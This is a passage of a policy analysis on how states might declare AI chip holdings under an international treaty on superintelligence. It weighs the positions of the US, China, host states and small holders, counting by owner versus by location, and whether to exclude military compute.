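A treaty would have to specify whether chips count toward a country's total when a company buys them, when they enter the country or when someone switches them on. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a personal newsletter, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so counting the stored chips could raise a Chinese total of 1.9 million by almost a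 third.

### What the main holders might accept

No state has yet had to decide whether to declare its compute under a treaty, so the assessments below are inferences. They also assume that governments want an agreement, though MIRI's team acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

#### The United States

The United States would probably agree to declare a minimum. If its share of Stanford HAI's world total is 72 per cent, it has about 12 million H100-equivalents. Declaring "at least 10 million" would tell rivals almost nothing they couldn't read on Epoch AI's website, and would supply most of any plausible threshold. The United States has also published totals for its nuclear forces, which are more sensitive than compute figures.

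The United States would be much less likely to accept a detailed register that China could read. American law protects companies' information while the federal government holds it. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information and confidential business information from disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Neither law would bind the staff of an international secretariat. The Senate must also approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and senators from states with large data centres would presumably hear from the companies that own them.

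US policymakers are interested mainly in tracking chips abroad. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that they increasingly favour technology that locates chips, as a way to catch smugglers. Among the bills before Congress, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Both could help the government find American chips in other countries, but neither would give it the count of domestic chips it would need to declare an exact total.

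#### China

China would probably resist disclosing an exact figure more strongly than the United States would. China's total is less well known, disclosing it would reveal the scale of smuggling, and Chinese diplomats already argue that openness about numbers favours the stronger side. China's State Secrets Law lets the government classify information about defence, the economy and technology, so officials would presumably need high-level approval to give the figure to foreigners.

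Declaring a minimum could avoid much of this. China could declare at least 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what it made or imported legally, and leave everything else out. Inspectors could check the declared chips without seeing any smuggled ones. The figure would reveal something about Huawei's production, but analysts publish estimates of that too. The treaty's total would be too low, but the missing chips would be only a few per cent of the world's compute.

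China might disclose more in exchange for access to chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, the United States could replace some of its country-wide bans with narrower rules. That would give China a reason to cooperate. But checks on use are more intrusive than a count, and the United States would have to trust them enough to give up an existing restriction. China joined the IMF's reserves survey only on negotiated terms, so it seems more likely to offer some disclosure in exchange for something it wants than to refuse outright.

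#### States that host foreign-owned data centres

A host state has to know whether the chips on its territory count towards its own total or that of the owner's country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where a company has its headquarters and where it operates, and notes that neither link alone establishes government control. The host can inspect the building and cut off its electricity, but the owner's government may be able to order the company to leave.

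The choice between counting by owner and counting by location also affects who can bring the treaty into force. Suppose the figures in the five-state example are by owner, and 150 of A's 600 units are in data centres in C. Without A, the other four states hold 370 units by ownership but 520 by location. If the threshold were 500 and the treaty counted by location, those four could bring it into force by including chips owned by A's companies, even though A had never joined.

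Host countries would probably prefer to count compute by location, because it gives them more weight in the treaty. Their main concern would be foreign ownership of the chips. If one American company owns most of the chips in a country, its contracts may prevent the host from revealing the national total. A host that depends on American chips would also have reason to follow the US government's position.

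Some host countries may fear what a careful count would find. Epoch AI cites a report that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The report doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the other 50,000, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. But if Malaysia had to declare its chips, its government would need to find out where they were, and the answer could lead to new American restrictions. A state in that position would probably accept secretariat-only access more readily than sharing with other members.

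#### Small holders

Small compute holders have less reason to worry about exposing military secrets. Their main difficulty is practical, since a government with two data centres may have no one assigned to count chips, as the missing Arms Trade Treaty reports suggest.

The treaty could excuse D and E from declaring. A, B and C together hold 860 units, enough to meet the threshold of 800 without them. But if the secretariat published that total, B could calculate an upper limit for A's holdings only 15 per cent above the true figure, compared with 33 per cent if the total included all five states. The exemption would therefore work best if the secretariat announced only that the states had met the threshold.

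### Leaving military compute out

Governments will probably ask to exclude military compute, and might not consent to a treaty without that exclusion. With it, defence ministries wouldn't have to explain their systems to foreign officials, and inspectors would have no reason to enter military sites. MIRI's web draft has no such exclusion and covers all large clusters in a country, though it allows the agency to adapt its methods to a site's importance for national security.

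Excluding compute lowers the declared total. If each of the five states left out 20 per cent of its compute, the total would be 776 and the treaty would not take effect, though each state might reasonably think its own exclusion was too small to matter.

The larger problem is deciding what counts as military. Armed forces can rent commercial cloud services, and both *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* caution that a cluster's location and owner don't show who is using it. Suppose 20 of A's 600 units are in purely military data centres and another 100 are in commercial ones that do some work for the armed forces. A could declare 580 under a narrow definition of military or 480 under a broad one.

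Chinese universities raise the same question. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are negligible in a national total, but a rule that treated every institution with such ties as military might remove a good deal of Chinese compute from the count.

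Excluding military chips from a declaration can also help rivals estimate how many there are. Suppose A has 40 military units and declares the other 560. If foreign analysts can estimate A's total to within 2 per cent, they will put it between 588 and 612, subtract 560 and conclude that A has 28 to 52 military units. If their error is 10 per cent, they learn only that A has no more than 100. If A had declared all 600, they could not have worked out how many were military, however good their estimate of the total.

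A minimum such as "at least 550" hides the military chips better than excluding them from the count. Other states would not know whether state A had counted them, and A could prove the figure using civilian data centres alone.

A minimum figure is no use if the treaty later limits how much compute each state may have. Members would then have to count military chips towards the limit or accept that it covered only civilian ones. They should settle this before ratification. Otherwise, one state might agree to the initial count assuming its military sites would stay closed, while another agreed assuming those sites would eventually open.
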